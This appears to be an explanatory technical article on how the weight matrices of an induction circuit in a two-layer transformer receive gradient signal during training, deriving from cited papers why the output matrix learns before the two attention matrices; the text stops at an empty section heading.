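# The order in which the weight matrices of an induction circuit receive gradient signal during training

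## The induction circuit, its matrices and what it means for one to learn first

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behavior depends on its weight matrices, which start out random. Training changes them by gradient descent, a long series of small steps meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the text. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in successive layers that forms during training and continues repeated patterns. If "a b" occurred earlier in the text, the circuit raises the probability of "b" after the next "a". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such circuits in small two-layer transformers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues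 (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked them to a sudden improvement early in the training of larger ones.

Each matrix in the circuit is of little use alone. The second head matches on information that only the first head can supply, and neither head improves the prediction until another matrix turns the retrieved token into an output. Theoretical work on simplified two-layer transformers nonetheless predicts that the matrices learn from the top down, starting with the one nearest the output and ending with the one nearest the input. Testing that prediction requires knowing what each matrix does and defining what counts as learning first, which is not obvious.

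### One pass through the circuit

At every position the transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream. It begins as the sum of two embeddings: $w_E(z_t)$, which stands for the token $z_t$ at position $t$, and $p_t$, which stands for the position itself. Each layer then adds its own output to the sum. Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel, in which layers can use different directions of one vector space without disturbing each other. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head with query, key, value and output matrices $W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O$ updates position $t$ like this:

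$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + W_O W_V \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,x_s, \qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp\big((W_K x_s)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\big((W_K x_r)^\top (W_Q x_t)\big)}$$

The attention weights $a_{ts}$ are positive and sum to one. A weight is large when the query $W_Q x_t$ has a large inner product with the key $W_K x_s$. So the query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form.

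In the sequence m a b k a, the correct next token is b. In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position attends to the preceding position and adds a transformed copy of the token there to the current position. Position 3 then holds b and a marker for "preceded by a", while position 4 holds k and a marker for "preceded by b". At position 5, where the current token is a, the query of the second-layer induction head matches the marker "preceded by a". The head therefore attends to position 3 and copies b, and the output matrix turns the copy into a higher score for b as the next token. The marker is necessary because a head that could match only the tokens themselves would attend to the earlier a at position 2, copy it, and predict a.

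| Matrix | First layer (previous-token head) | Second layer (induction head) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | presents the current position | presents the current token |
| Key | makes a position match the query of the position after it | makes a position match if its marker names the current token |
| Value | picks up the token at the attended position | picks up the token at the attended position |
| Output | adds that token as a "preceded by" marker | turns that token into a prediction of the same token |

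*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) trains only three of the eight matrices. It sets both query matrices to the identity, so each layer's key matrix takes the place of the whole query-key product, whereas an ordinary transformer trains the two factors separately. It also freezes the embeddings, both value matrices and the first layer's output matrix at random values. That leaves the output matrix $W_O^2$ and the key matrices $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$, where the superscript gives the layer.

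### Weights as associative memories

The circuit still works with half of it frozen at random values, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, even when there are more of them than dimensions. If the entries of a $d$-dimensional vector are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$, the vector has length close to 1, and two such vectors have an inner product of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is about 0.09 at $d=128$, the size Bietti and colleagues use in their main experiments. Multiplying an embedding by a frozen random matrix likewise gives a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the old one. The new vector can serve as a "preceded by" marker, which only needs to be a recognisable second version of the token that later layers can distinguish from the token itself.

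Near-orthogonality also gives the trained matrices a simple reading. Let $u_i$ be input embeddings and $v_j$ output embeddings, and suppose

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top .$$

Each term $v_j u_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix that turns $u_i$ into $v_j$ and sends any vector orthogonal to $u_i$ to zero. The score $v_j^\top W u_i\approx\alpha_{ij}$ measures how strongly $W$ links $i$ to $j$. A matrix of this form is an associative memory. When the embeddings are not exactly orthogonal, the stored pairs interfere, and each adds a little noise to the scores of the others. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, therefore count an association as stored when its score is higher than that of every other output for the same input. By this criterion, a $d\times d$ matrix can store up to roughly $d^2$ associations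 between random embeddings, compared with at most $d$ if the embeddings must be exactly orthogonal.

The task of Bietti and colleagues consists of character sequences in which a few trigger tokens always have the same successor within one sequence, while that successor changes from sequence to sequence. The network therefore cannot memorise the answer and has to copy it from the context. With $Q$ for the set of tokens that can be triggers, $N$ for the size of the vocabulary, $T$ for the length of the sequence and $w_U(k)$ for the output embedding of token $k$, the finished circuit needs these three memories:

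$$W_K^1=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^2=\sum_{k\in Q}w_E(k)\,\big(W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k)\big)^\top,\qquad W_O^2=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_U(k)\,\big(W_V^2w_E(k)\big)^\top$$

The first-layer attention matrix links each position to the one before it. The second-layer attention matrix links each trigger to its own "preceded by" marker, and $W_O^1W_V^1$ is the frozen random product that makes the marker. The output matrix links the copied version of each token to the prediction of that token. (The query stands on the left in both attention matrices here. The proofs in the paper's appendix put the key on the left, which transposes them.)

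These targets specify which pairs to link but not how strongly, and the strength matters a good deal for attention. If one position out of 256 has a score of 1 and the other 255 score 0, the right position receives $e/(e+255)$, or about 1 percent, of the attention. To give it 90 percent, the score must rise to about 7.7. An attention matrix can therefore hold every correct association while the head still averages over nearly the whole text.

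### Gradient size and gradient signal

The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a matrix $W$, written $\nabla_W L$, is a matrix of the same shape. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of $W$ grows, so gradient descent moves $W$ in the direction of $-\nabla_W L$. The population gradient is the average over the whole data distribution. Real training computes the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples, so it depends on each token's frequency in that batch rather than its true frequency. Kim and colleagues show that associations rare enough to be missing from most batches enter the matrix only sporadically.

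Gradients fit the associative-memory picture well. For a single matrix between fixed input and output embeddings, Bietti and colleagues derive the population gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss:

$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(p(k\mid z)-\hat p_W(k\mid z)\big)\,w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^\top\Big]$$

Here $p(k\mid z)$ is the true probability that token $k$ follows input $z$, and $\hat p_W(k\mid z)$ is the model's estimate. Each training step adds outer products to $W$, each weighted by how much $\hat p_W(k\mid z)$ underestimates $p(k\mid z)$ for that pair. Gradient descent therefore builds an associative memory even if nobody designed one. It stores the associations that reduce the loss at that step, which need not belong to the induction circuit.

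The gradient norm is the Frobenius norm $\|\nabla_W L\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures the gradient's size but not its direction. The gradient signal is the part of the gradient that pushes $W$ towards its target $W_*$. One way to measure it is to multiply $-\nabla_W L$ and $W_*$ entry by entry and add up the products. Because $W_*$ is a sum of outer products, the result equals the total rate at which a step raises the scores of the wanted associations.

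A two-dimensional case shows how far apart the two can be. Let the vocabulary consist of a and b, equally common as inputs, with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on both the input and the output side. The wanted memory copies each token to itself, so $W_*$ is the identity matrix. In the data, the next token is a copy of the input 2 percent of the time and is simply a the other 98 percent. At $W=0$ the model gives both tokens a probability of one half, and the formula yields

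$$-\nabla_W L = 0.98\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\-0.25&-0.25\end{pmatrix}+0.02\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with the weight 0.98 raises the score of a and lowers the score of b, whatever the input. Its norm is 0.5, and its signal is $0.25-0.25=0$, so all the signal comes from the matrix with the weight 0.02. Their weighted sum has a norm of 0.49 and a signal of 0.01. Suppose that $W$ then learns only the overall frequency of a, so that the model predicts a with probability 0.99 for either input. The same formula now gives a norm of 0.01 and a signal of 0.01. The norm has fallen by a factor of 49, but the signal for copying has not changed. Somebody watching only the norm would conclude that $W$ had done most of its learning, even though it had not begun to copy.

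Trained transformers go through something similar. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a copying task in which one fixed generic token replaced the correct answer half of the time. Their two-layer model first learned to predict the generic token, within very few steps, and then more slowly built the induction mechanism. Large gradient norms can also come from sources unrelated to the data's answers. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports gradient norms token by token for the query, key and value pathways, in models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters trained from scratch and in pretrained language models. The key gradients and especially the value gradients spike at the first token of the text, while the query gradients stay comparatively flat. A ranking of the matrices by total gradient norm could easily reflect that spike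 rather than the order in which a circuit forms.

### Three orders that can disagree

"The output matrix learns first" can mean at least three things.

- Signal order: the output matrix is the first to receive a gradient that points towards its target, however weakly.
- Threshold order: it is the first to hold its target associations at some stated strength.
- Peak order: it is the first whose gradient norm reaches its maximum.

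Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that most earlier theory analyzes training one matrix at a time, with the other components frozen. Because the researcher chooses the order, such a proof shows that each matrix has a usable gradient signal at its stage, but not that the matrices would learn in that order if they were all trained together.

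Papers use different thresholds to determine threshold order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces each of the three matrices to a single number and counts a matrix as having emerged when its number first reaches 1/2. Bietti and colleagues use a memory recall probe, the fraction of a matrix's target associations that it already ranks above all rivals. This probe measures only ranking, so an attention matrix that gave the right position 1 percent of the attention would still score 100 percent if every other position got less.

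Signal order and threshold order differ whenever a late signal is strong enough. For example, one matrix might receive a steady signal of 0.01 per unit of time from the start, while another receives nothing until time 30 and 0.1 per unit of time after that. The second would reach a threshold of 1/2 at time 35, and the first at time 50. Muşat and colleagues describe a late, strong signal of this sort in the induction circuit, where the first attention layer receives a "very strong gradient" once the other two matrices are in place. That layer still finishes last in their model, but the definitions don't guarantee this order.

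Of the three orders, peak order is the most loosely tied to the order in which the matrices learn. The gradient of the output matrix is a product of the prediction error and the mixture of tokens that the induction head retrieves. While attention is uniform over $T$ positions, one occurrence of the right token makes up only $1/T$ of that mixture. Once attention has focused on that token, it makes up nearly all of the mixture. Unless the prediction error has already shrunk in proportion, the output matrix may get its largest gradient at the very end, long after it was the first to learn its associations. The optimiser weakens the link between peak order and learning order further. Muon, a recent alternative to plain gradient descent, replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same singular directions and, in its exact form, has every non-zero singular value set to 1, as Kim and colleagues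 explain. Muon can therefore update two matrices with steps of the same size even when their gradients differ a thousandfold in size.

In a large model, one must also specify which head is meant. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models of about a billion parameters through pretraining. Most of the heads that do induction at the end had the pattern within about 1 percent of training. Other heads, some of them dominant, also had it at intermediate checkpoints but later lost it. Researchers who trace the final heads backwards therefore follow a different set of matrices from those who screen every checkpoint afresh, and the two groups can disagree about the order even if they agree on the threshold.

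## The output matrix: a signal that exists before attention works

At the start of training the attention scores are close to zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly and outputs roughly the average of the context. This average loses the order of the tokens but still depends on which tokens are present. In a context of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 65, where one position holds the correct next token and the others are random, a token makes up 1.9 percent of the context on average when it is the correct next token and 1.5 percent when it is not. The output matrix can learn from this difference before either attention matrix is useful.

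### The task and the simplified model

Bietti and colleagues generate their sequences from the character statistics of a small Shakespeare dataset with 65 different characters. After most characters, they draw the next one from global bigram probabilities, which depend only on the current character and are the same in every sequence. Within a sequence, each trigger character is always followed by the same output character, which they redraw for each new sequence. The triggers themselves are either the same in all sequences (fixed triggers) or redrawn for each sequence (random triggers), usually in proportion to how common each character is.

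An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer learns this well. On output characters after the first occurrence, it reaches over 99 percent accuracy with fixed triggers and 95 percent with random ones, compared with about 55 percent for a one-layer model. The simplified model keeps the two layers but freezes the embeddings and most of the attention matrices. It trains $W_K^1$, $W_K^2$, $W_O^2$ and a linear feed-forward matrix in the second layer.

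The feed-forward matrix acts on each position separately, so it can learn which character usually follows the current one but cannot use earlier characters in the context. It learns these global bigrams early, so the attention heads mainly have to learn to predict the trigger outputs.

### From prediction error to class averages

The gradient formula in the previous section, Lemma 1 of the paper, follows from the chain rule. The score of token $k$ given input $z$ is $\xi_k=w_U(k)^\top W w_E(z)$. If the answer is $y$, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $\xi_k$ is $\hat p_W(k\mid z)-\mathbb 1\{y=k\}$, where the indicator $\mathbb 1\{y=k\}$ is 1 if $y=k$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $w_U(k)w_E(z)^\top$. The formula is the product of these two derivatives, summed over $k$ and averaged over the data. The averaging replaces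 the indicator with the true probability $p(k\mid z)$.

In that lemma the input is one clean token embedding. The output matrix instead receives a sum of hundreds of vectors, most of them irrelevant. Lemma 2 covers this case by allowing any random vector $x$ as the input. The same two derivatives now give

$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_k w_U(k)\Big(\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{y=k\}\,x\big]-\mathbb E\big[\hat p_W(k\mid x)\,x\big]\Big)^\top .$$

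The first expectation equals $p(y=k)\,\mu_k$, where $\mu_k=\mathbb E[x\mid y=k]$ is the average input among the examples with answer $k$. Dividing the second expectation by $p(y=k)$ gives a similar average $\hat\mu_k$, in which each input counts in proportion to how strongly the model predicts $k$ for it. Hence

$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_k p(y=k)\,w_U(k)\,(\mu_k-\hat\mu_k)^\top .$$

At $W=0$ the model gives every token the probability $1/N$. If all answers are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is then simply the overall average input $\mu$, and one gradient step of size $\eta$ produces

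$$W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k w_U(k)\,(\mu_k-\mu)^\top .$$

The formula depends on the inputs only through their class averages, so any component with the same average for every answer cancels in $\mu_k-\mu$, however large it is in a single example. Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with the input $x=w_E(y)+p_t$, the embedding of the answer plus that of a random position. Both vectors have length close to 1, and the position can't be identified as irrelevant from a single example. But the average of $p_t$ is the same for every $y$, so it cancels. After one step, the score of token $k$ is about $\eta/N$ if $k$ is the answer and close to zero otherwise, at any position.

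### One step on the averaged context

To apply the lemma to the induction task, Bietti and colleagues simplify the data further. A trigger occurs once at a random position, its output $o$ follows at position $t_o$, and the trigger returns at the end of the sequence, where the model must predict $o$. All the other tokens are uniformly random. The trainable matrices start at zero, so both layers attend uniformly. The input to the output matrix is then

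$$x=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}W_V^2\Big[w_E(z_t)+p_t+\frac1t\sum_{s\le t}\Phi_1\big(w_E(z_s)+p_s\big)\Big],\qquad \Phi_1=W_O^1W_V^1 .$$

The brackets contain the token itself, its position, and the output of a first-layer head, which mixes in all earlier tokens because it does not yet single out the previous one.

Most of this cancels in $\mu_k-\mu$. The positions do not depend on the answer, and neither do the random tokens or the trigger. What is left is the answer itself, which enters $x$ by two routes. Directly, it contributes $\frac1T W_V^2w_E(o)$, because it occupies one of the $T$ positions. It also leaks through the first layer. Every position from $t_o$ onwards has a share $1/t$ of the transformed answer $\Phi_1w_E(o)$, and the second layer averages over all these positions. Write $\tau$ for the expected value of $\sum_{t=t_o}^{T}1/t$. Then, for different tokens $j$ and $k$ and up to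 terms smaller by a factor of $N$, the matrix after one step satisfies

$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2w_E(k)\approx\frac{\eta}{NT},\qquad w_U(j)^\top W_O^2W_V^2w_E(k)\approx 0,$$

$$w_U(k)^\top W_O^2W_V^2\,\Phi_1w_E(k)\approx\frac{\eta\,\tau}{NT}.$$

The first line is the memory that the finished circuit needs. The second is a spurious association, because the output matrix has also learned to predict $k$ from the marker "preceded by $k$". This association is substantial. If the answer is equally likely to be anywhere in the context, $\tau$ is about 1, so the two associations are equally strong. If the answer is always at position 10 of 256, $\tau$ is about 3.3.

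This association would hurt predictions once the rest of the circuit worked. In the sequence m a b k a, the induction head should attend to position 3, which holds b and the marker "preceded by a". The output matrix would then correctly raise the score of b by $\eta/(NT)$, but it would also raise the score of a by $\tau$ times as much. Later steps can undo this error, because once the model starts to predict a at such positions, it overestimates the probability of a and the gradient lowers the score again.

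### Correct rankings and near-chance predictions

For $N=65$ and $T=256$, the strength $\eta/(NT)$ is $\eta/16{,}640$, or about $6\times10^{-5}\,\eta$. With $\eta=1$, the larger of the two step sizes in the paper's experiments, and a clean input containing only the embedding of b, the probability of b rises from 1.53846 percent (chance) to 1.53855 percent. Raising it to one half in a single step would require an $\eta$ of about 69,000.

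The memory recall probe nevertheless counts b as learned, because multiplying the whole matrix by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking depends on the size of $\eta/(NT)$ relative to the interference from other stored pairs, which scales by the same factor. At $d=128$ this interference is so weak that even several terms together seldom raise a wrong token's score above the right one's.

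Training inputs are much less favorable than a clean embedding. The answer makes up only $1/T$ of the average, so the direct association raises its score by about $2.3\times10^{-7}\,\eta$. More steps help only up to a limit set by uniform attention. In the simplified data, the best prediction that ignores token order gives each token a probability equal to its share of the context, since the answer could be at any position. The correct token then gets 1.9 percent on average, and guessing the most frequent token is right about 4 percent of the time. With uniform attention, even a perfect output matrix would therefore barely reduce the loss.

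Near-chance predictions simplify the theory because the model's error stays easy to calculate when the next matrix takes its first step. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) uses a small first step for this reason, and large steps afterwards.

Starting the output matrix at zero is also convenient, but more artificial. If its entries start as random Gaussian values with variance $1/d$, its initial scores are around 0.09 in size at $d=128$. Bietti and colleagues note that this random part plays a minor role when $d$ is large, but that is true only after the learned scores have grown larger than it. At $6\times10^{-5}$ per step, this would take about 1,500 steps. Actual training on the task needs far fewer, partly because the momentum of 0.9 in their optimiser multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by up to ten. Repeated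 triggers also help, because a trigger that makes up 5 percent of a sequence puts its output at about 13 of 256 positions instead of one.

### How much data the first step needs

The derivation so far uses the population gradient, which averages out chance variation. In a finite sample, the difference is easy to miss because the number of b's in a random context of 256 tokens typically varies by about 2, and the answer adds only 1.

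Bietti and colleagues test the one-step solution on sampled data by estimating the class averages from a limited number of batches. Each batch has 32 sequences of 256 tokens, 8,192 tokens in all, with five random triggers per sequence and uniformly random outputs. The accuracy of this one-step estimate is

$$R_1=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\Big\{k=\arg\max_{k'}\,\big(W_V^2w_E(k')\big)^\top(\mu_k-\mu)\Big\}.$$

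For each answer $k$, this checks whether the shift in the average context points more towards $k$ than towards any other token. The researchers vary the dimension from 32 to 2,048 and the amount of data up to about 40 batches. They find that a handful of batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, is enough for the estimate to pick out relevant signal, and that accuracy improves with dimension. They compare dimensions using 5, 10 and 20 batches (about 41,000, 82,000 and 164,000 tokens).

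When they train only the output matrix, on the output tokens, a higher dimension similarly makes learning faster between 32 and 1,024 dimensions. With a tuned learning rate, 128 dimensions are enough to learn within a few iterations. With one fixed learning rate, the low-dimensional models learn even more slowly, which they attribute to the standard scaling of the initial weights. Training this matrix alone is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and they suggest that a higher dimension makes the problem better conditioned.

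$R_1$ is an easier test than it looks. Its $x$ averages only the token embeddings, without the positions or the first layer's output, so it excludes the spurious association. $R_1$ also fixes the answer and compares inputs, whereas the recall probe for the output matrix fixes the input and compares answers. If b happens to be the answer too often in a small sample, every input gets a higher score for b. This can make the recall probe pick b wrongly, but it hardly affects $R_1$.

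Vural and colleagues separate these sources of error in a related one-layer task, in which the answer depends on one marked token in a sequence of random ones. Their value matrix does the job of the output matrix here. With $M$ training sequences and $\eta=1$, its first step from uniform attention consists of three parts:

- a wanted part of strength $1/(NT)$, the same scaling as in the induction task;
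- a bias that comes from answers being over- or under-represented in the sample;
- noise of size about $1/\sqrt{NTM}$, from chance variation in the contexts.

Measured by its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, the noise is smaller than the wanted part only when $M$ exceeds $NT$, which would be 16,640 sequences for $N=65$ and $T=256$. But their theorem also covers cases with far fewer sequences, provided there are enough for every token to appear as the marked one. Learning can succeed in these cases because the noise is spread over all pairs of tokens, while the wanted part is concentrated on the correct pairs. This makes it plausible that 10 or 20 batches, only 320 or 640 sequences, gave a usable estimate in the induction task. The comparison is loose because their theory assumes contexts shorter than the vocabulary, and the contexts in the Shakespeare task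 are longer.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more cautious result. The model must copy the output associated with a trigger that occurs twice. The embeddings include the identity of the previous token, so one layer is enough, and the output matrix is merged into the value matrix. Training takes one step on this merged matrix, starting from zero, and then one on the merged key-query matrix. If all training sequences have $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before each trigger and there are $N_{\mathrm{trg}}$ possible triggers, the guarantee requires roughly $N^5\ell^2/N_{\mathrm{trg}}^2$ sequences for the first step but only $N^3/N_{\mathrm{trg}}^2$ for the second. The $\ell^2$ factor appears because a uniform average dilutes the answer. So the output matrix can learn first, but its step needs more data, at least according to the bounds in this proof.

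The bound seems very pessimistic. For one of their experiments, with 16 tokens, two triggers and $\ell$ between 3 and 8, the general form of the bound gives about 38 million sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. They trained on 8,192, and the induction pattern still became dominant in the key-query matrix.

### When the average contains no signal

Researchers had seen attention models learn from the plain average before anyone applied the idea to induction circuits. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, studied translation and text classification with one attention head added to LSTMs, older networks that read text word by word. They argued that such a model first learns which input word goes with which output word, from how often the two occur together, and only then learns where to attend. To analyze the early phase, they replaced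 the model with a bag of words, which averages the input embeddings. At initialization, the probability that input word $i$ gives to output word $o$ grows in proportion to $C_{i,o}-\bar C_i$, an excess over an average like the one that drives learning in Lemma 2. Here $C_{i,o}$ is the number of times the two words occur in the same sentence pair, divided by the length of the input, and $\bar C_i$ is its average over all output words.

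They also trained the full model with its attention frozen at uniform and measured which input words it had linked to each output word. On a German-to-English translation dataset, the position that a normally trained model attended to most ranked in the top 5 percent by the frozen model's word links 36 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent by chance. With word links from the normally trained model, the figure was 55 percent. A model with uniform attention can therefore learn much, but not all, of the word knowledge that later guides attention.

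In their most useful experiment for the induction circuit, the model had to copy its input, and every input was a reordering of the same 40 words. The correct word was always in the context, but so was every other word, so the average was the same for all answers. In the notation of Lemma 2, $\mu_k=\mu$ for every $k$, and the first step is zero. Over 20 random seeds, the model sometimes failed to learn the task. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, it succeeded every time. The answer therefore has to be more common in contexts where it is correct than in contexts where it is not.

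Some runs succeeded even with the 40 fixed words. Snell and colleagues sorted the random starting values of the attention head into good ones, from which a single head learned the task, and bad ones, from which it did not. A model whose eight heads all had bad starting values was likely to fail, but one good head among the eight was enough for it to learn. In a real model, attention is never exactly uniform at the start, and chance unevenness can apparently supply the signal that the average lacks.

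## The two attention matrices: why their signal waits for the output matrix

An attention matrix affects the prediction only by shifting a head's attention between positions. Such a shift can lower the loss only if some positions yield a better output than others. While the output matrix is zero, every position yields an output of zero, so the second-layer attention matrix has a gradient of exactly zero. The first-layer attention matrix is one stage further from the output, because it only changes what the second layer can match on. Bietti and colleagues derive closed-form expressions for both gradients, which show how each depends on the matrices above it.

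### The gradient of the second-layer attention matrix

With the key on the left, as in the paper's proofs, the second-layer attention matrix $W$ gives position $t$ the attention score $u_t=x_t^\top W x_T$, where the vector at the last position, $x_T$, acts as the query. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $a_t$. Writing $\Phi_2=W_O^2W_V^2$, the next-token score of $k$ is

$$\xi_k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t .$$

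At $W=0$ every attention weight is $1/T$. Raising the score $u_s$ slightly then adds $1/T$ per unit to $a_s$ and, because the weights must sum to one, takes $1/T^2$ per unit from every weight, including $a_s$ itself. Combining this with the derivative of the cross-entropy loss gives Lemma 4 of the paper:

$$-\nabla_W L\big|_{W=0}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k}\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k\mid X)\big)\frac1T\sum_{t}w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t\,(x_t-\bar x)\,x_T^\top\Big],$$

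where $X$ is the whole context and $\bar x$ is the average of the $x_t$. The formula is easier to read after collecting everything that depends on $k$ into one number per position,

$$G_t=\sum_k\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k\mid X)\big)\,w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t .$$

This is the gain from attending to position $t$, the rate at which the loss falls as $a_t$ rises. Since the deviations $x_t-\bar x$ sum to zero, subtracting the average gain $\bar G$ changes nothing, and the gradient becomes

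$$-\nabla_W L\big|_{W=0}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_t(G_t-\bar G)(x_t-\bar x)\,x_T^\top\Big].$$

The sum over $t$ is a covariance, across positions, between a position's gain and the contents of its vector. A gradient step links the query to whatever high-gain positions contain more of than other positions do.

The output matrix enters only through the factor $w_U(k)^\top\Phi_2x_t$. If $W_O^2=0$, every gain is zero, so $W_K^2$ does not move at any learning rate. Once a training step has given $W_O^2$ its copying associations, each has strength $\alpha=\eta/(NT)$. If predictions are still near $1/N$ at that point, the gain is about $\alpha(\mathbb 1\{z_t=y\}-1/N)$, which is larger at positions that hold the answer than at the others.

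With a random output matrix, the gradient of $W_K^2$ is non-zero, but it points towards the target only by chance. If outputs are uniform and independent of the trigger, the population signal depends only on the score that the output matrix gives token $k$ for an input $k$, averaged over all $N$ tokens. For 65 tokens and $d=128$, this average typically has a magnitude of about 0.011 and is as likely to be negative as positive. A negative average pushes the induction head's attention away from the right position.

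Training the output matrix settles the sign. At $\eta=1$, each step adds about $6\times10^{-5}$ to all 65 scores in the same direction. The learned part would exceed a chance average of 0.011 after about 180 such steps, while a single association would take about 1,500 to exceed its own noise. So the second-layer attention matrix can begin to receive a reliable signal well before the output matrix ranks every token correctly.

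### How an untrained first layer supplies a match

For $W_K^2$ to receive a gradient signal, the right position must have a high gain and also contain something that matches the query. The previous-token head should supply that match by writing the marker "preceded by a", but it has not learned anything yet. Its uniform attention still leaves a weak version of the marker.

Bietti and colleagues simplify the second layer at this point, so that queries and values contain only token and position embeddings and keys contain only the first layer's output. The key at position $t$ is then

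$$\kappa_t=\frac1t\sum_{s\le t}\Phi_1\big(w_E(z_s)+p_s\big).$$

Each key is an average over the tokens so far, so the preceding token has a share of $1/t$ in it. In the sequence m a b k a, the keys contain these shares of the markers for a and b:

| Marker | Position 1 (m) | Position 2 (a) | Position 3 (b) | Position 4 (k) | Position 5 (a) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
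| b | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The answer b is at position 3, where the share of a's marker exceeds its mean by 0.037. A gradient step on this one example therefore links the query a to a's marker, as the finished circuit requires. But it links the query to b's marker almost five times as strongly, because the share of b's marker exceeds its mean by 0.177. The unwanted link disappears only when the gradient averages over many sequences, because when a is the trigger, it is always both the query and the token before the answer, while b is the answer in only one sequence in $N$.

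For a trigger whose output first appears at position $t_o$, the expected excess is

$$\gamma_T=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{t_o}-\frac1T\sum_{t=t_o-1}^{T}\frac1t-\frac1{T^2}\Big].$$

At $T=256$ this is about 0.087 if the answer is always at position 10 and 0.005 if it is always at position 128. If all positions are equally likely, it is about 0.016, or roughly $4/T$. Bietti and colleagues use a lower bound of order $1/T$ because they expect $t_o$ to lie around the middle of the sequence.

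The causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones, is essential here. Without it, uniform attention would give every position the same average of the whole sequence, so every $\kappa_t-\bar\kappa$ would be zero and $W_K^2$ would have nothing to match on. Muşat and colleagues give a similar explanation for a task with pairs of items and labels. The label directly after an item retains a larger share of that item than any other label does, because each later label averages over more tokens.

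### How large the signal is compared with the error

One gradient step with these keys gives the paper's equation 25. For a marker $i$ and a query $j$,

$$(\Phi_1w_E(i))^\top W_K^2\,w_E(j)\approx\frac{\alpha\eta}{TN}\Big\{\Omega\Big(\frac1T\Big)\mathbb 1\{i=j\}+O\Big(\frac TN\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\Omega(1/T)$ means at least a constant times $1/T$, and $O(T/N)$ means at most a constant times $T/N$. The whole expression is proportional to $\alpha$, the strength of the output matrix. With $N=65$, $T=256$, $\eta=1$ for both steps and the answer equally likely to be anywhere, a correct association in $W_K^2$ gains about $6\times10^{-11}$, a millionth of what the output matrix gained per association in its first step.

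Taken literally, the formula guarantees that correct associations outweigh wrong ones only if the signal, $1/T$, is much larger than the error, $T/N$. The vocabulary size $N$ must therefore be much larger than $T^2$, which is 65,536 for contexts of 256 tokens. The experiments use a vocabulary of 65 tokens, so the error the formula allows is about 1,000 times the signal.

The error term arises because the answer may also occur by chance elsewhere in the context, with a probability of about $1/N$ at each of up to $T$ positions. The proof bounds the effect of each repeat separately. Bietti and colleagues call this bound crude and note that comparing sequences with and without a fixed answer would allow a much finer one.

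In the idealised setting, a symmetry argument removes the need for $N$ to exceed $T^2$. The token shares in every key sum to one, so the token shares in $\kappa_t-\bar\kappa$ sum to zero. For a fixed query $j$, the scores of all $N$ markers in $W_K^2$ therefore also sum to zero. All tokens other than $j$ play the same role in uniformly random data, so their markers must have equal scores. If the correct marker has score $c$, each wrong marker has $-c/(N-1)$. At $N=65$ and $T=256$, chance repeats reduce $c$ by only about 4 percent. The requirement therefore comes from the proof technique, not the learning problem. The symmetry argument assumes exactly orthogonal embeddings, uniform tokens and equal strengths in the output matrix, and none of these holds exactly for Shakespeare's characters in 128 dimensions.

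The symmetry also places no constraint on positions. Kawata and colleagues show the consequences in a one-layer model whose embedding already contains the previous token. If every training sequence has exactly $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before each trigger, the answer is always at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at $2\ell+3$. With one possible trigger, the key-query step then links those two positions as strongly as it links the trigger to its marker. In their experiment with two triggers and $\ell=3$ throughout, the positional link was stronger. Varying $\ell$ spreads the positional signal over many pairs of positions, while the signal for the induction pattern accumulates over all lengths. Adding possible triggers strengthens the positional signal relative to the induction signal, because the induction signal is divided among more associations. So a trained output matrix gives the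 attention matrix a useful gradient, but that gradient can favour any feature that reliably marks the answer's position.

### The gradient of the first-layer attention matrix

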